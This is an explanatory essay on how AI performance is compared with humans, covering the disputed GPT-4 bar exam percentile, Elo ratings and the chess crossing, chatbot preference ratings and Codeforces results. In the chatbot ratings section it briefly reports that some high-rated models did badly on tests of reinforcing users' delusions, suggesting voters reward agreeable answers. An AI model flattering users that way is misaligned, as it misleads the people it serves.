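The best-documented dispute over an AI percentile concerns the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers. Half of its 400 points come from multiple-choice questions and half from written work. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, gives GPT-4 a score of 298, at about the 90th percentile of test takers, and GPT-3.5 a score of 213, at about the 10th. This jump of about 80 percentile points was the largest on any exam in the report. On the LSAT, the law school admission test, the jump was about 48.

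*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment behind the claim and reports a score of 297 for GPT-4. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 49.2% for ChatGPT and about 68% for the average student. Two members of the team, a law professor and a practising attorney, graded the written answers.

#### Where the 90th percentile came from

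The organisation that writes the bar exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI did not explain how it computed GPT-4's percentile. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found the only documented basis in an early draft by Katz and colleagues, where a footnote cited a percentile chart from a recent exam. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the benchmark was the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois.

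Most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were retaking it. Repeat takers tend to score lower, so the median on the February chart was about 264 points, compared with about 282 on the July chart.

Martínez therefore looked up GPT-4's score in three other groups. For July candidates he could use another Illinois chart. Nobody had published a distribution for first-time takers, so he constructed one by assuming a normal curve. Official data gave first-time takers an average of 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Since examiners scale the written half to match, he doubled that figure to get an average total of 287.6. For the spread, he used New York's pass mark and the share of people who failed there. If x is the pass mark, μ the average and z the number of standard deviations from the average at which a normal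 curve has that share of people below it, the standard deviation is

σ = (x − μ) / z

His table of percentiles implies a standard deviation of about 35 points. To compare GPT-4 with people who had passed, he removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark.

| Comparison group | Median score | GPT-3.5 (213 points) | GPT-4 (298 points) | Jump | GPT-4, written half only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
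| February candidates, Illinois | 264 | 2nd | about 90th | 88 | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 282 | 1st | 68th | 67 | 48th |
| First-time takers | 288 | 2nd | 62nd | 60 | 42nd |
| People who passed | about 301 | 0 | 45th–48th | 45–48 | 15th |

The July figure sometimes appears as the 69th percentile because Martínez's abstract says GPT-4 scored "below the 69th". Both figures in the last row also come from his paper. The results section gives the 45th percentile for 298 points, and the abstract gives the 48th, which his table lists for 300.

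The fitted curve for first-time takers is probably too wide. It places 7% of them above 340 points, but the Illinois chart shows only 1% of all July candidates above that score, and about three quarters of July candidates nationally are first-time takers. This hardly affects GPT-4's percentile, because its score is close to the average. The choice of curve would matter much more for a model that scored 340. An earlier version of the paper, Martínez (2023), put GPT-4 at the 63rd percentile instead of the 62nd.

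#### What the group does to the jump

The reported jump of 80 percentile points mixed figures from different charts. GPT-3.5 would have been near the 2nd percentile on the February chart, not the 10th, so the February jump should have been about 88 points. Among people who passed, the jump was about half that. All four jumps describe the same gain of 85 exam points, or about 2.4 standard deviations on the fitted curve. Among people who passed, the first 57 of those exam points do not raise the percentile, because nobody in that group scored below 270.

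The density rule also casts doubt on comparisons between exams, because two jumps that look very different in percentiles can be fairly similar in standard deviations. Martínez found the bar exam result startling partly because the jumps on other tests were much smaller, such as 36 percentile points on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate admissions. But on a normal curve, a 36-point rise from the 63rd percentile to the 99th covers 2.0 standard deviations, and an 80-point rise from the 10th to the 90th covers 2.6.

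The choice of group can even change the shape of progress. Suppose an AI had gained ten exam points a year, starting from 250. Martínez's table gives these percentiles:

| Year | Score | February candidates | July candidates | People who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 26 | 16 | 0 |
| 1 | 260 | 44 | 27 | 0 |
| 2 | 270 | 58 | 37 | 0 |
| 3 | 280 | 73 | 48 | 15 |
| 4 | 290 | 85 | 59 | 31 |
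| 5 | 300 | 90 | 70 | 48 |
| 6 | 310 | 94 | 82 | 62 |

The AI's progress slows sharply when it is ranked against February candidates, from 18 percentile points in the first year to 4 in the last. Its progress is almost perfectly steady when it is ranked against July candidates. When it is ranked against people who passed, its percentile does not change for two years, and then the AI seems to improve rapidly.

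The comparison group also determines whether GPT-4 had passed a landmark. Its score of 298 was above the median for February candidates, July candidates and first-time takers, but just below the median for those who passed. It is therefore correct to say that AI overtook the median bar candidate in March 2023, but not that it overtook the median qualified lawyer then, even if we accept the exam as a measure of lawyers.

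#### The essays and the prompt

GPT-4's weakest results were on the written half, which Martínez considers closer to what lawyers do. He also doubted the score of 140 out of 200. Official graders receive training, use a detailed scoring guide and first grade a common set of 30 essays to make sure they agree. Katz and colleagues instead compared GPT-4's answers with good answers from real candidates in Maryland, whose scores are unknown. The two graders knew they were reading a model's work, though outside lawyers who received blinded samples gave scores at least as high.

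A modest grading error can change a percentile a lot near the middle of a distribution, where many people have similar scores. Martínez calculates that if GPT-4's essays deserved nine fewer points, its percentile on the essay half of the exam would fall from the 48th to the 31st among July candidates, and from the 15th to below the 5th among people who passed.

The wording of the prompt had a similar effect on the multiple-choice half. Martínez reproduced the original result almost exactly, at 75.6% correct. Simply asking GPT-4 to answer the question reduced the score to 70.9%, while a tailored prompt with worked examples raised it to 79.5%. That difference of 8.6 percentage points in raw score moves GPT-4 from the 70th percentile of July candidates to the 95th.

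#### The reply

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and had used results from before the pandemic, which may have set law students back. If it did, GPT-4 would rank higher against later candidates, but their evidence of a setback was only anecdotal. Neither argument bears on the main objection, that most February candidates have already failed once. OpenAI declined to comment, according to Tech Brew's *Can GPT-4 do as well on the bar exam as OpenAI claims?* (2024).

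Martínez has the better case on the percentile. The conclusion that GPT-4 passed the exam is much safer, because it does not depend on a comparison group. Katz and colleagues list pass marks from 260 to 273 points, and GPT-4 scored 297. Martínez accepts that the essay grades would have to be wildly wrong for GPT-4 to have failed. He also calls the improvement over GPT-3.5 impressive, perhaps more impressive than OpenAI had reported, because GPT-3.5 started from a lower percentile.

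The figures became less accurate as people repeated them. Oranje, writing in the exam organisation's magazine, gave the 90th and 10th percentiles as results on the multiple-choice test, although OpenAI had reported them for the whole exam. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* said the 15th percentile on essays came from a comparison with first-time takers, but it came from the comparison with people who passed. Later research has adopted the correction, and *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) reports Martínez's percentiles instead of OpenAI's.

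### Checking a percentile claim

A reader can test most percentile claims with the following questions.

1. Who is in the comparison group? "Test takers" may be mostly people who failed last time, and the contest percentiles of coding models compare them with people who enter programming contests, not with programmers in general.
2. Where does the distribution come from? An official table for the same exam is best. A chart from another year or a similar exam is weaker, and a fitted normal curve is least reliable near the top.
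3. Do both ends of a jump use the same group? If not, part of the jump may come from the change of group.
4. What was the raw score, and how many people were in the group? *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025), which gave an AI model the citation exams that American law reviews use to select student editors, is a good example to follow. For each exam it recorded the model's raw score, its percentile, the number of human takers and the approximate score needed for selection. With 50 takers, one person is worth two percentile points.
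5. Did the AI and the people take the same test? Check for omitted questions, different graders, and prompts tuned to the exam.
6. Did people have a reason to score as high as they could? On the bar exam, a pass is all that counts. In Alexander (2024), *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez compares candidates to recruits who must run a seven-minute mile and have little reason to train for a faster one. The best scores on such a test may be well below what people could achieve.
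7. Does the percentile cover the whole test or one part of it? GPT-4 was at the 86th percentile of July candidates on multiple choice and the 48th on written work.
8. Where on the curve did the change happen? Before comparing two gains, convert them to raw scores or, if a normal curve fits the group, to standard deviations. Above about the 99th percentile, ask for the AI's result next to those of named top performers, because the percentile will barely move however fast the AI is improving.

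## Ratings: what an Elo point measures

Ratings still separate performers near the top of the human range, where percentiles barely change. A chess player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent should score about 76% of the available points in their games, whether the two are beginners or grandmasters.

### From winning odds to Elo points

The usual Elo formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a positive strength. The odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. Bradley and Terry described the model in 1952, unaware that Zermelo had introduced it in 1929 (Jerdee and Newman, 2023, *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*).

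In a reply to *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Toby Ord compares a contest to drawing a ticket from a hat. Each player puts in as many tickets as they have strength, and the owner of the ticket drawn at random wins. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

In the Elo model, odds multiply, so if A is a three-to-one favorite over B, and B is a three-to-one favorite over C, then A is a nine-to-one favorite over C. This lets the system compare players who have never met.

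An Elo rating R is the logarithm of strength, with 400 points for each factor of ten:

R = 400 · log₁₀(strength) + constant

The constant cancels when we subtract one rating from another. If D is A's rating minus B's, the odds in A's favour are 10^(D/400), and

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

This is the Rasch formula with an opponent in place of a test item. One log-odds unit equals about 174 Elo points.

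| Rating lead | Odds in favour of the stronger player | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

A draw in chess counts as half a point, so these odds compare points scored, not wins and losses.

Every 120 Elo points roughly doubles a player's odds against a fixed opponent. An AI that gains the same number of points each year therefore grows exponentially in strength. Ord considers strength the natural scale and thinks chess ratings should have used it directly instead of its logarithm.

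The physicist Arpad Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, compared the rating and strength versions of the scale. If a novice rated 1,000 is given a strength of 1, an expert rated 2,000 has a strength of 316 and a world champion rated 2,700 has a strength of 17,780. The expert is 59% of the way from novice to champion in rating points, but less than 2% of the way in strength. Both versions predict the same result for every game, so we cannot use game results to determine which one shows the true distance.

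In practice, a federation starts from a player's old rating and corrects it after each event:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K sets how much each game changes a player's rating. With K at 20, a player rated 200 points above an opponent gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat. If the player wins 76% of the games, the gains and losses cancel out.

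### Why chess moved towards the logistic curve

Elo started from the assumption that a player's performance varies from game to game along a normal curve, not from the Bradley–Terry model. He set the curve's standard deviation at 200 points, the traditional width of a chess class such as "expert". The difference between two players' performances then has a standard deviation of about 283 points (200 × √2), and the stronger player wins any game in which they perform better than their opponent.

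On the normal curve, a 200-point lead gives odds of 3.17 to 1. The logistic formula gives √10, or 3.16, so the two curves nearly coincide for close opponents. They differ more when the gap is large. At 600 points, Elo's comparison gives the stronger player 98.3% on the normal curve (odds of 58 to 1) and 96.9% on the logistic one (31 to 1).

Elo gave two reasons to prefer the logistic curve. First, very good and very bad results occur more often in long records than a normal curve predicts, perhaps because those records combine tournaments of different lengths, which measure a player with different precision. Second, the logistic curve has a simple formula, so a computer needs no table. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* shows that the logistic curve follows exactly if performances have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve that statisticians use for extreme values.

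Chess has only partly moved from the normal curve to the logistic formula. In the 1986 second edition of his book, Elo wrote that the American federation and the World Chess Federation, FIDE, both used the logistic formula in their computer programs. But the FIDE (2023) regulations, in force since March 2024, still include the table that Elo derived from the normal curve. An older FIDE handbook page, *Some comments on the Rating system*, describes the logistic formula as a close approximation to the tables and directs officials to use the tables.

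The choice of curve hardly matters for games between similar players, but it affects how long the human range appears. A player who scores 1% against the champion is 798 points behind on the logistic curve and 677 points behind in FIDE's table. The ends of the range are further apart still. At a gap of 2,100 points, the logistic formula predicts that the weaker player will score about one point in 178,000 games. Nobody can check that by playing, so the length of the range in points depends on chaining together the results of many games between closer opponents.

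### The chess crossing on three scales

The chess record that AI Impacts compiled runs from about 800 in 1957 to 2,902 in 2006, a gain of 43 points a year. The table uses a straight line between these two results and, to keep the arithmetic simple, a rating of 2,900 for both the best human and the 2006 program.

| Year | Elo rating | Share of the range covered, in Elo | Strength, if the best human = 100 | Expected score against the best human |
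|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 800 | 0% | 0.0006 | 0.0006% |
| 1967 | 1,229 | 20% | 0.007 | 0.007% |
| 1977 | 1,657 | 41% | 0.08 | 0.08% |
| 1987 | 2,086 | 61% | 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 1996 | 2,471 | 80% | 8.5 | 7.8% |
| 2003 | 2,771 | 94% | 48 | 32% |
| 2006 | 2,900 | 100% | 100 | 50% |

Measured in Elo points, AI makes this passage at a steady pace over 49 years. Measured in strength, it hardly seems to leave the beginner's level for the first three decades, and it covers half the distance in the last 120 Elo points, which take just under three years. Its expected score against the best human passes 1% only in 1987, and about 42 of the 49 percentage points from there to 50% come in the last decade.

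When a program's score rises fastest depends on its opponent's rating. Against a beginner rated 800, the same program would go from scoring 50% in 1957 to 99% by the mid-1970s, and its score would barely rise after that. A report that AI "suddenly started winning" may therefore mainly reflect which opponent it played.

The straight line is only an illustration, and real progress was less regular. The line gives a rating of 2,514 for 1997, which would have made Deep Blue a heavy underdog against Kasparov, whom it beat that year. The starting point is also uncertain, because AI Impacts found estimates from 800 to 1,200 for programs of the 1950s and 1960s. If the 1957 program was rated 1,200 instead of 800, the average gain falls from 43 points a year to 35. On the strength scale the difference is negligible, because either rating is less than a hundredth of one per cent of the champion's strength.

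AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives an earlier estimate that chess programs took roughly forty years to go from a rating of 1,300 to 2,800. The chart behind that figure apparently dates from before 1993, so the chart's final years were a projection.

Faster computers could explain much of a steady rise in Elo. Grace reports that each doubling of hardware made chess programs 30 to 60 points stronger. If hardware doubles every 18 months, it adds 20 to 40 points a year, which is between about half and nearly all of the observed gain. Computing power and playing strength both grew exponentially, and because Elo is logarithmic, the ratings rose in a straight line.

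Doubling computing power helped less in chess than in some other games. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* describes research on the board game Hex in which a program with twice its opponent's computing power won about two thirds of the games, a lead of 120 Elo points.

Chess programs did not slow down after passing the best human. They gained a further 47 points a year, and by July 2020 the top program on the Swedish list that AI Impacts used was rated 3,558. But draws between strong engines make ratings at that level harder to interpret.

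### Is the human range wide or narrow?

People use the chess record as evidence in a dispute about how quickly AI will pass from ordinary to exceptional human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that an "Einstein" and a "village idiot" have brains of almost the same design, so they would be very close together on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar picture, and the forum discussion *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* calls it the Yudkowsky–Bostrom intelligence chart.

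If the human range is that narrow, AI might cross it very quickly. In Scott Alexander's example from *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), an AI that reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030 might, for all we know, match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

Grace says AI has usually taken decades to cross the human range. Besides chess and Go, she cites backgammon, which took about two decades. *The range of human intelligence* adds checkers, where a program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952 but did not beat the second-highest-rated player in history until 1994. The fastest case is the quiz show Jeopardy!, where AI went from the level of a weaker champion to beating the best in two or three years. That covers only the top of the range, and the page's guess is that the whole range would have taken at least a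 decade. Most of the page's examples are board games, a limitation noted on the page.

AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* argues that the similarity of human brains doesn't imply that AI will cross the human range quickly. People with nearly identical bodies run at very different speeds, as *The range of human intelligence* points out. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, but that doesn't mean a better machine is easy to build. Similarly, harmful mutations could produce large differences between people even if improving on the best human brain is very hard.

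Alexander found Grace's evidence convincing and tried to reconcile it with the argument from brains. One possibility is that brains evolved for other purposes and play chess inefficiently, just as a powerful computer that could only run Minecraft would do arithmetic inefficiently, because its owner would have to build a calculator out of blocks. Weak players would then be close to the bottom of the possible range, however capable their brains are. Alexander thought that self-driving cars counted against this, because driving uses abilities that evolution shaped, yet AI had spent years between the worst and best human drivers.

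Another possibility is that AI is far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so its average stays within the human range for a long time. Alexander found it surprising that the average would be in that range so often. He was most drawn to a third explanation, that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the differences among humans are large.

#### What is a matter of scale

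Part of the disagreement about how widely human ability varies comes from not naming a scale. In *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, one participant says that the gap in chess ability between Magnus Carlsen and the median person is 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median person and a "dumb" one. Another doubts that human intelligence varies even by a factor of two. AI Impacts cites chess ratings of 800 for a beginner, 1,500 for an average player and 2,882 for Carlsen at his peak. With these ratings, the gap between Carlsen and the average player is twice the gap between the average player and the beginner in Elo points, but about 2,900 times that gap in strength.

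Alexander ran into the same difficulty with the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (a factor of five against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (five units against two). The chart of mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot and Einstein has no stated unit, so nobody can test whether its distances are right.

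#### What is a matter of fact

The time AI took to cross the human range doesn't depend on the scale used to measure skill. If "narrow" means that the crossing takes days or months, chess and Go are counterexamples. Go also shows how much a rating model can add to the evidence from a single match. AI Impacts dates the end of the Go crossing to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. Three games are weak evidence, but a later version won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat him. By the rating model's chain rule for odds, the later version was stronger than Ke Jie as long as the earlier one could win more than 11% of games against him.

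It is not yet known whether general AI will resemble these games. Grace estimates very roughly that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 Elo points, compared with 30 to 60 for doubling a chess program's hardware. At those rates, crossing the whole 2,100-point range would take seven doublings for something that scales like a brain and 35 to 70 for a chess program. With a doubling every 18 months, seven doublings take about ten years. The 300-point figure depends on loose correlations and on another writer's unsupported guess, so it shows only that a much faster crossing is conceivable. *The range of human intelligence* also accepts that self-improving AI could cross the range faster than past programs did.

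Grace has the stronger argument about past AI, and Yudkowsky has since said that he underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein. But neither the slow progress of chess programs through the human skill range nor the similarity of human brains shows how long an AI that can do research would take to cross that range.

### Luck, match length and separate pools

An Elo point measures a change in the odds of winning, which depend on the players' skill and on the contest itself, most clearly on how much luck it involves. Jerdee and Newman model luck as a coin toss that decides some share of the contests, while skill decides the rest. If a coin toss decided half of all chess games, a player who now scores 76% against an opponent would score 63%, and the gap between them would shrink from 200 points to 92. Even a perfect player could win only 75% of games against a beginner,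 a lead of 191 points.

Most real games of luck are less extreme, but they still have fewer distinguishable levels of skill. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (2015) estimates how many steps fit between the weakest and strongest players if the better player at each step wins about 75% of the time. The estimates are 35 to 40 for Go, 16 for chess, about 4 for backgammon and 1 or 2 for poker.

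These estimates can reverse a comparison of AI's speed in two games. AI took about 20 years to cross the human range in backgammon and more than 30 in Go, but each step took about five years in backgammon and only about one in Go. Backgammon has few steps partly because dice decide many games, so the small number doesn't necessarily mean that its players differ less in skill.

Step counts also depend on the definition of a step and on who plays. *Ludometrics* (2018) describes a chain of players in which each beats the next at least 60% of the time, and suggests that the chain would have 10 to 15 players for chess and two or three for the dice game Yahtzee. The chess figure looks too low, because the range from 800 to 2,882 contains about 30 such steps.

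Jerdee and Newman estimate the skill gap between typical players rather than between the best and worst, because the gap between the extremes grows as more people take part. They measure it in steps, where a player one step ahead wins 73% of the time. The gap was 1.17 steps in online chess, 1.44 in tennis and 1.73 in international football. They point out that these figures combine the complexity of the game with the range of people who compete, so the lower figure for chess doesn't mean it is a simpler game than tennis.

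Longer matches widen Elo gaps because luck averages out over many games. Suppose one player wins 60% of single games against another, with no draws. If each game is rated separately, the stronger player leads by 70 Elo points. If only the result of a best-of-nine match is rated, the same player wins 73% of matches and leads by 176 points. With best-of-25 matches, the lead grows to 296 points, though neither player's skill has changed.

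Some rating systems correct for this. *Simulating backgammon players' Elo ratings* (2015) gives the formula that FIBS, an online backgammon server, uses for a match to N points:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D√N/2000))

A 200-point rating lead then means a 56% chance of winning a one-point match, 67% in a nine-point match and 76% in a 25-point match. For a 25-point match, the formula is identical to the one for chess, because √25/2000 is 1/400. The correction is accurate only if the square root is the right scaling, and according to the analysis there is probably no strong theoretical reason for using it.

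Longer matches widen the rating gaps between players but don't change the date when an AI draws level with a champion. If the two are evenly matched in single games, they are also evenly matched in a best-of-25 match, provided neither tires nor adapts. They also remain evenly matched if a coin toss decides some of the games.

Equal ratings indicate equal strength only if both come from the same pool of opponents. The zero point of a rating scale is arbitrary, so we could add 500 points to everyone in a pool without changing any prediction. *The US Chess Rating system* (Glickman and Doan, 2025) describes six rating systems for one federation, covering regular, quick and blitz chess over the board and online. The formulas apply to each system separately, so a rating of 2,000 in one does not necessarily indicate the same skill as 2,000 in another.

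At 43 points a year, a 100-point offset between the Swedish computer list and the human list would shift the estimated date of the chess crossing by a little over two years. That is serious for anyone who wants the exact year, but minor for a crossing that took about half a century. The same offset would be far more serious if AI had crossed the range in three years.

### Preference ratings of chatbots

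The website LMArena gives chatbots Elo-type ratings based on users' votes. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* found that the ratings of leading models rose almost linearly with release date, at a fitted rate of about 159 points a year. If the points have their usual meaning, voters would prefer a leading model to one released a year earlier about 71% of the time, and the odds that a leading model wins a vote against a fixed opponent grow exponentially with release date.

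Chatbots gained rating points nearly four times as fast as chess programs, which gained 43 a year, but they didn't necessarily improve four times as fast, because the size of a point depends on the voters and their prompts. When both answers are good enough, many votes are close to coin tosses, and the rating gap between the models shrinks, as it does in a game of luck. Harder prompts or more attentive voters could turn the same difference in ability into a larger rating gap.

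The ratings also measure what voters like, which may differ from what is correct. In mid-2025 several models scored above the fitted line: OpenAI's GPT-5 by 24 to 36 points, depending on the version, DeepSeek's R1 by 43 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 71. R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did badly on tests of whether a chatbot reinforces its users' delusions, which fits the suspicion that voters reward agreeable or persuasive answers. This evidence is weak, because leading models in general were above the line by then and the site had changed its methods.

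These ratings can't show when AI passed through the human range, because no people compete in the pool. A rating of 1,450 doesn't place a chatbot above or below the median lawyer or the best novelist. To make that comparison possible, the site would have to include answers written by people in the same anonymous votes. The ratings would then show when voters began to prefer the AI's answers, which may happen before those answers are better if voters can't check them.

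## Competitive programming from 2024 to 2026 on four scales

Codeforces allows a direct comparison between people and AI systems, which LMArena's votes do not. AI developers test their models on past Codeforces contests and place the results in the human standings. OpenAI has reported ratings and percentiles for a series of models. The first four rows of the table appear in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), and the paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) repeats them and adds the last two. The model o1-ioi is a version of o1 with extra training for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students.

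| System | First reported | Rating | Percentile | Approximate world rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 September 2024 | 808 | 11 | 79,500 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 1,258 | 62 | 34,000 |
| o1 | 12 September 2024 | 1,673 | 89 | 9,800 |
| o1-ioi | 12 September 2024 | 1,807 | 93 | 6,300 |
| o1-ioi, choosing its best answers | February 2025 | 2,214 | 98 | 1,800 |
| o3 | 20 December 2024 | 2,724 | 99.8 | 180 |

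The date for o3 is the day OpenAI announced it, and Fortune (2024) covered the announcement that same day. OpenAI first gave o3's rating as 2,727, then as 2,724 in the paper. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, four months before OpenAI reported that model's rating.

The ranks are converted from the percentiles using a count by 123gjweq2, a Codeforces user who found 89,352 active contestants in early 2024. Active contestants were those who had entered at least six contests, including one in the past six months.

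OpenAI's models made two steps of similar size in rating, first from GPT-4o to o1-ioi (at 1,807) and then from o1-ioi to o3.

| Measure | GPT-4o to o1-ioi | o1-ioi to o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating points gained | 999 | 917 |
| Percentile points gained | 82 | 6.8 |
| Places gained | about 73,000 | about 6,000 |
| Fall in the number of people ahead | 13-fold | 35-fold |

In percentiles, the first step is 12 times as large as the second, because most contestants are rated between 808 and 1,807 and few are rated higher. But the second step cut the number of contestants ahead of AI by a larger factor.

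### World rank

A world rank is the number of people ahead plus one, so it contains the same information as an unrounded percentile. The newsletter thezvi quotes a widely repeated post that put o3 in 175th place. OpenAI's paper says only that o3 would be among the top 200 active contestants. Both claims fit the reported percentile, since 0.2% of 89,352 people is about 179.

A given rating gain changes rank much more in the crowded middle than at the top. Between the ratings of GPT-4o and o1-preview, each point corresponded to about 100 places. In November 2024, the leaderboard shown beside the blog post *Codeforces rating distribution* ran from 3,386 in tenth place to 4,009 in first, an average of 69 points per place. First place was 186 points above second, and a gain of that size in the middle would have moved a model past about 19,000 people.

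One advantage of rank over percentile is that weaker contestants don't affect it. If 100,000 beginners rated below 808 joined the site, GPT-4o would rise from the 11th percentile to the 58th, while its rank would stay the same. But rank is more sensitive to changes among the leaders. The contestant tourist led the list in November 2024 with a rating of 4,009. By May 2026, tourist was sixth with 3,470, and the new leader had 3,792. An AI rated 3,800 would have ranked third in November 2024 and first in May 2026.

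### How OpenAI estimated the ratings

OpenAI estimated o3's rating by simulating 12 contests held between December 2023 and August 2024, because its models did not compete live. It worked out where o3's score would have placed it in each contest, then found the rating that best explained those placings. The method recovered the known ratings of human contestants, but 12 contests is a small sample.

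Each model had ten submissions per problem and needed only one to be correct. How the ten were chosen matters more than the number allowed. For o3, a learned scoring function picked them from 1,162 candidate solutions. On one problem rated 1,700, only nine of the 1,162 were correct, so ten random picks would have had an 8% chance of including a correct one. The scoring function's first correct pick was its fourth.

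The rating of 1,807 for o1-ioi did not include this kind of selection. OpenAI's full selection strategy raised the same model's rating to 2,214, so as many as 407 of the 917 points between o1-ioi and o3 may come from better selection rather than a better model. With selection for both models, the gap is 510 rating points and 1.8 percentile points.

Speed also affects ratings, because Codeforces awards more points for faster solutions. The day after OpenAI announced o3, raoxj (2024) argued in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* that the model might not need to solve problems rated anywhere near 2,700 to earn that rating. If it answered within the first minute, it could reach 2,700 in some contests by solving problems rated 2,100 to 2,400 about 60–80% of the time, along with all the easier ones.

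OpenAI's paper largely answers this objection. For each problem that o3 solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the people who had solved the problem after the same number of failed attempts. Using o3's real speed would have produced a higher rating. The results for individual problems also suggest that the rating is not too high:

| Problem rating | Problems | Solved by o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,000 | 43 | 40 |
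| 2,100 to 2,600 | 24 | 22 |
| 2,700 to 2,800 | 8 | 6 |
| 2,900 and above | 27 | 5 |

A problem's rating is meant to be the level at which a contestant has an even chance of solving it. With a rating of 2,724, o3 should therefore have solved about four of the eight problems rated 2,700 to 2,800, but it solved six. Its raw score was 72% of all the problems, while the best humans solved more than 85% in the contests they entered.

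The percentiles are less certain at the low end. Quan and colleagues put ChatGPT-4o at the 22nd percentile with a rating of 668, while OpenAI put GPT-4o at only the 11th percentile despite a higher rating of 808. For ratings around 1,260, the two teams' percentiles nearly agree, at the 64th and 62nd. The teams probably used different comparison groups, one with more beginners.

The comparison group matters even more when the contest changes. At the 2024 IOI, o1-ioi competed under the same conditions as the students and scored 213 points out of 600, which put it at the 49th percentile. The same system was at the 98th percentile on Codeforces. It chose its best answers to submit in both contests. When it was allowed 10,000 submissions per problem at the IOI instead of 50, it scored 362 points, just enough for a gold medal.

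### From o3 to the world finals

After o3, claims about OpenAI's progress often used world ranks. In early 2025, chief executive Sam Altman said an internal model would rank 50th, according to The Pulse's *OpenAI models' Codeforces elo ratings over time*. He also expected a model to rank first by the end of the year, according to 21CTO's *OpenAI’s Secret Internal Model Rivals Top Programmers*. A rise from 175th to 50th is only 0.14 percentile points.

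Ratings reported in 2026 were close to the top but not at it. A comparison by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 3,168 and DeepSeek's own V4 Pro at 3,206, which ForkLog equated with 23rd place in April. In February, Google's announcement *Gemini 3 Deep Think* had given that model's rating as 3,455, which would have been seventh on both leaderboards above. These ratings are not strictly comparable with o3's. According to Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), Deep Think had one attempt at each of 222 problems from 2025, with the easiest left out.

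Results from the finals of major contests allow firmer comparisons, because the AI systems faced new problems at the same time as the human contestants or under the same time limits.

| Contest | Human field | AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC World Finals, September 2025 | University teams | OpenAI: 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals, algorithm division, July 2026 | 12 of the world's best programmers | OpenAI: 8,300 points, 5 of 5 problems | 4,300 points, 3 of 5 |
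| IOI, August 2026 | School students | Nvidia: 535.4 points of 600 | 498.27 |

The ICPC is the main programming contest for university students. OpenAI's system combined GPT-5 with an experimental model. The system's first answer was right on 11 problems, and it needed nine submissions for the hardest, according to an OpenAI statement that Willison quotes. The result shows that AI had overtaken the best student team, but the best programmers of any age were not in the contest.

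AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites a stronger field. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved three of the five problems quickly, the fourth after about three hours and the fifth later in the seven-hour final. No human solved more than three. The runner-up, tour1st, had an AtCoder rating of 3,381, while the highest-rated finalist had 3,797, according to AtCoder's *【AWTF2026】Algorithm_English*. One contest therefore doesn't reliably rank the finalists precisely, but OpenAI's system scored nearly twice as many points as any of them.

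The AtCoder result can't be converted into a Codeforces rating. The two sites rate separate pools of contestants, and tourist's AtCoder rating of 3,797 was 327 points above tourist's Codeforces rating in May. Also, when a system beats everyone in its only contest, the result doesn't set an upper limit on its rating.

Nvidia's IOI result came from a system built for the contest and run under the students' limits on time, internet access and submissions. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes the system as apparently the first AI to outscore the top student on an IOI problem set. An OpenAI system had ranked sixth a year earlier.

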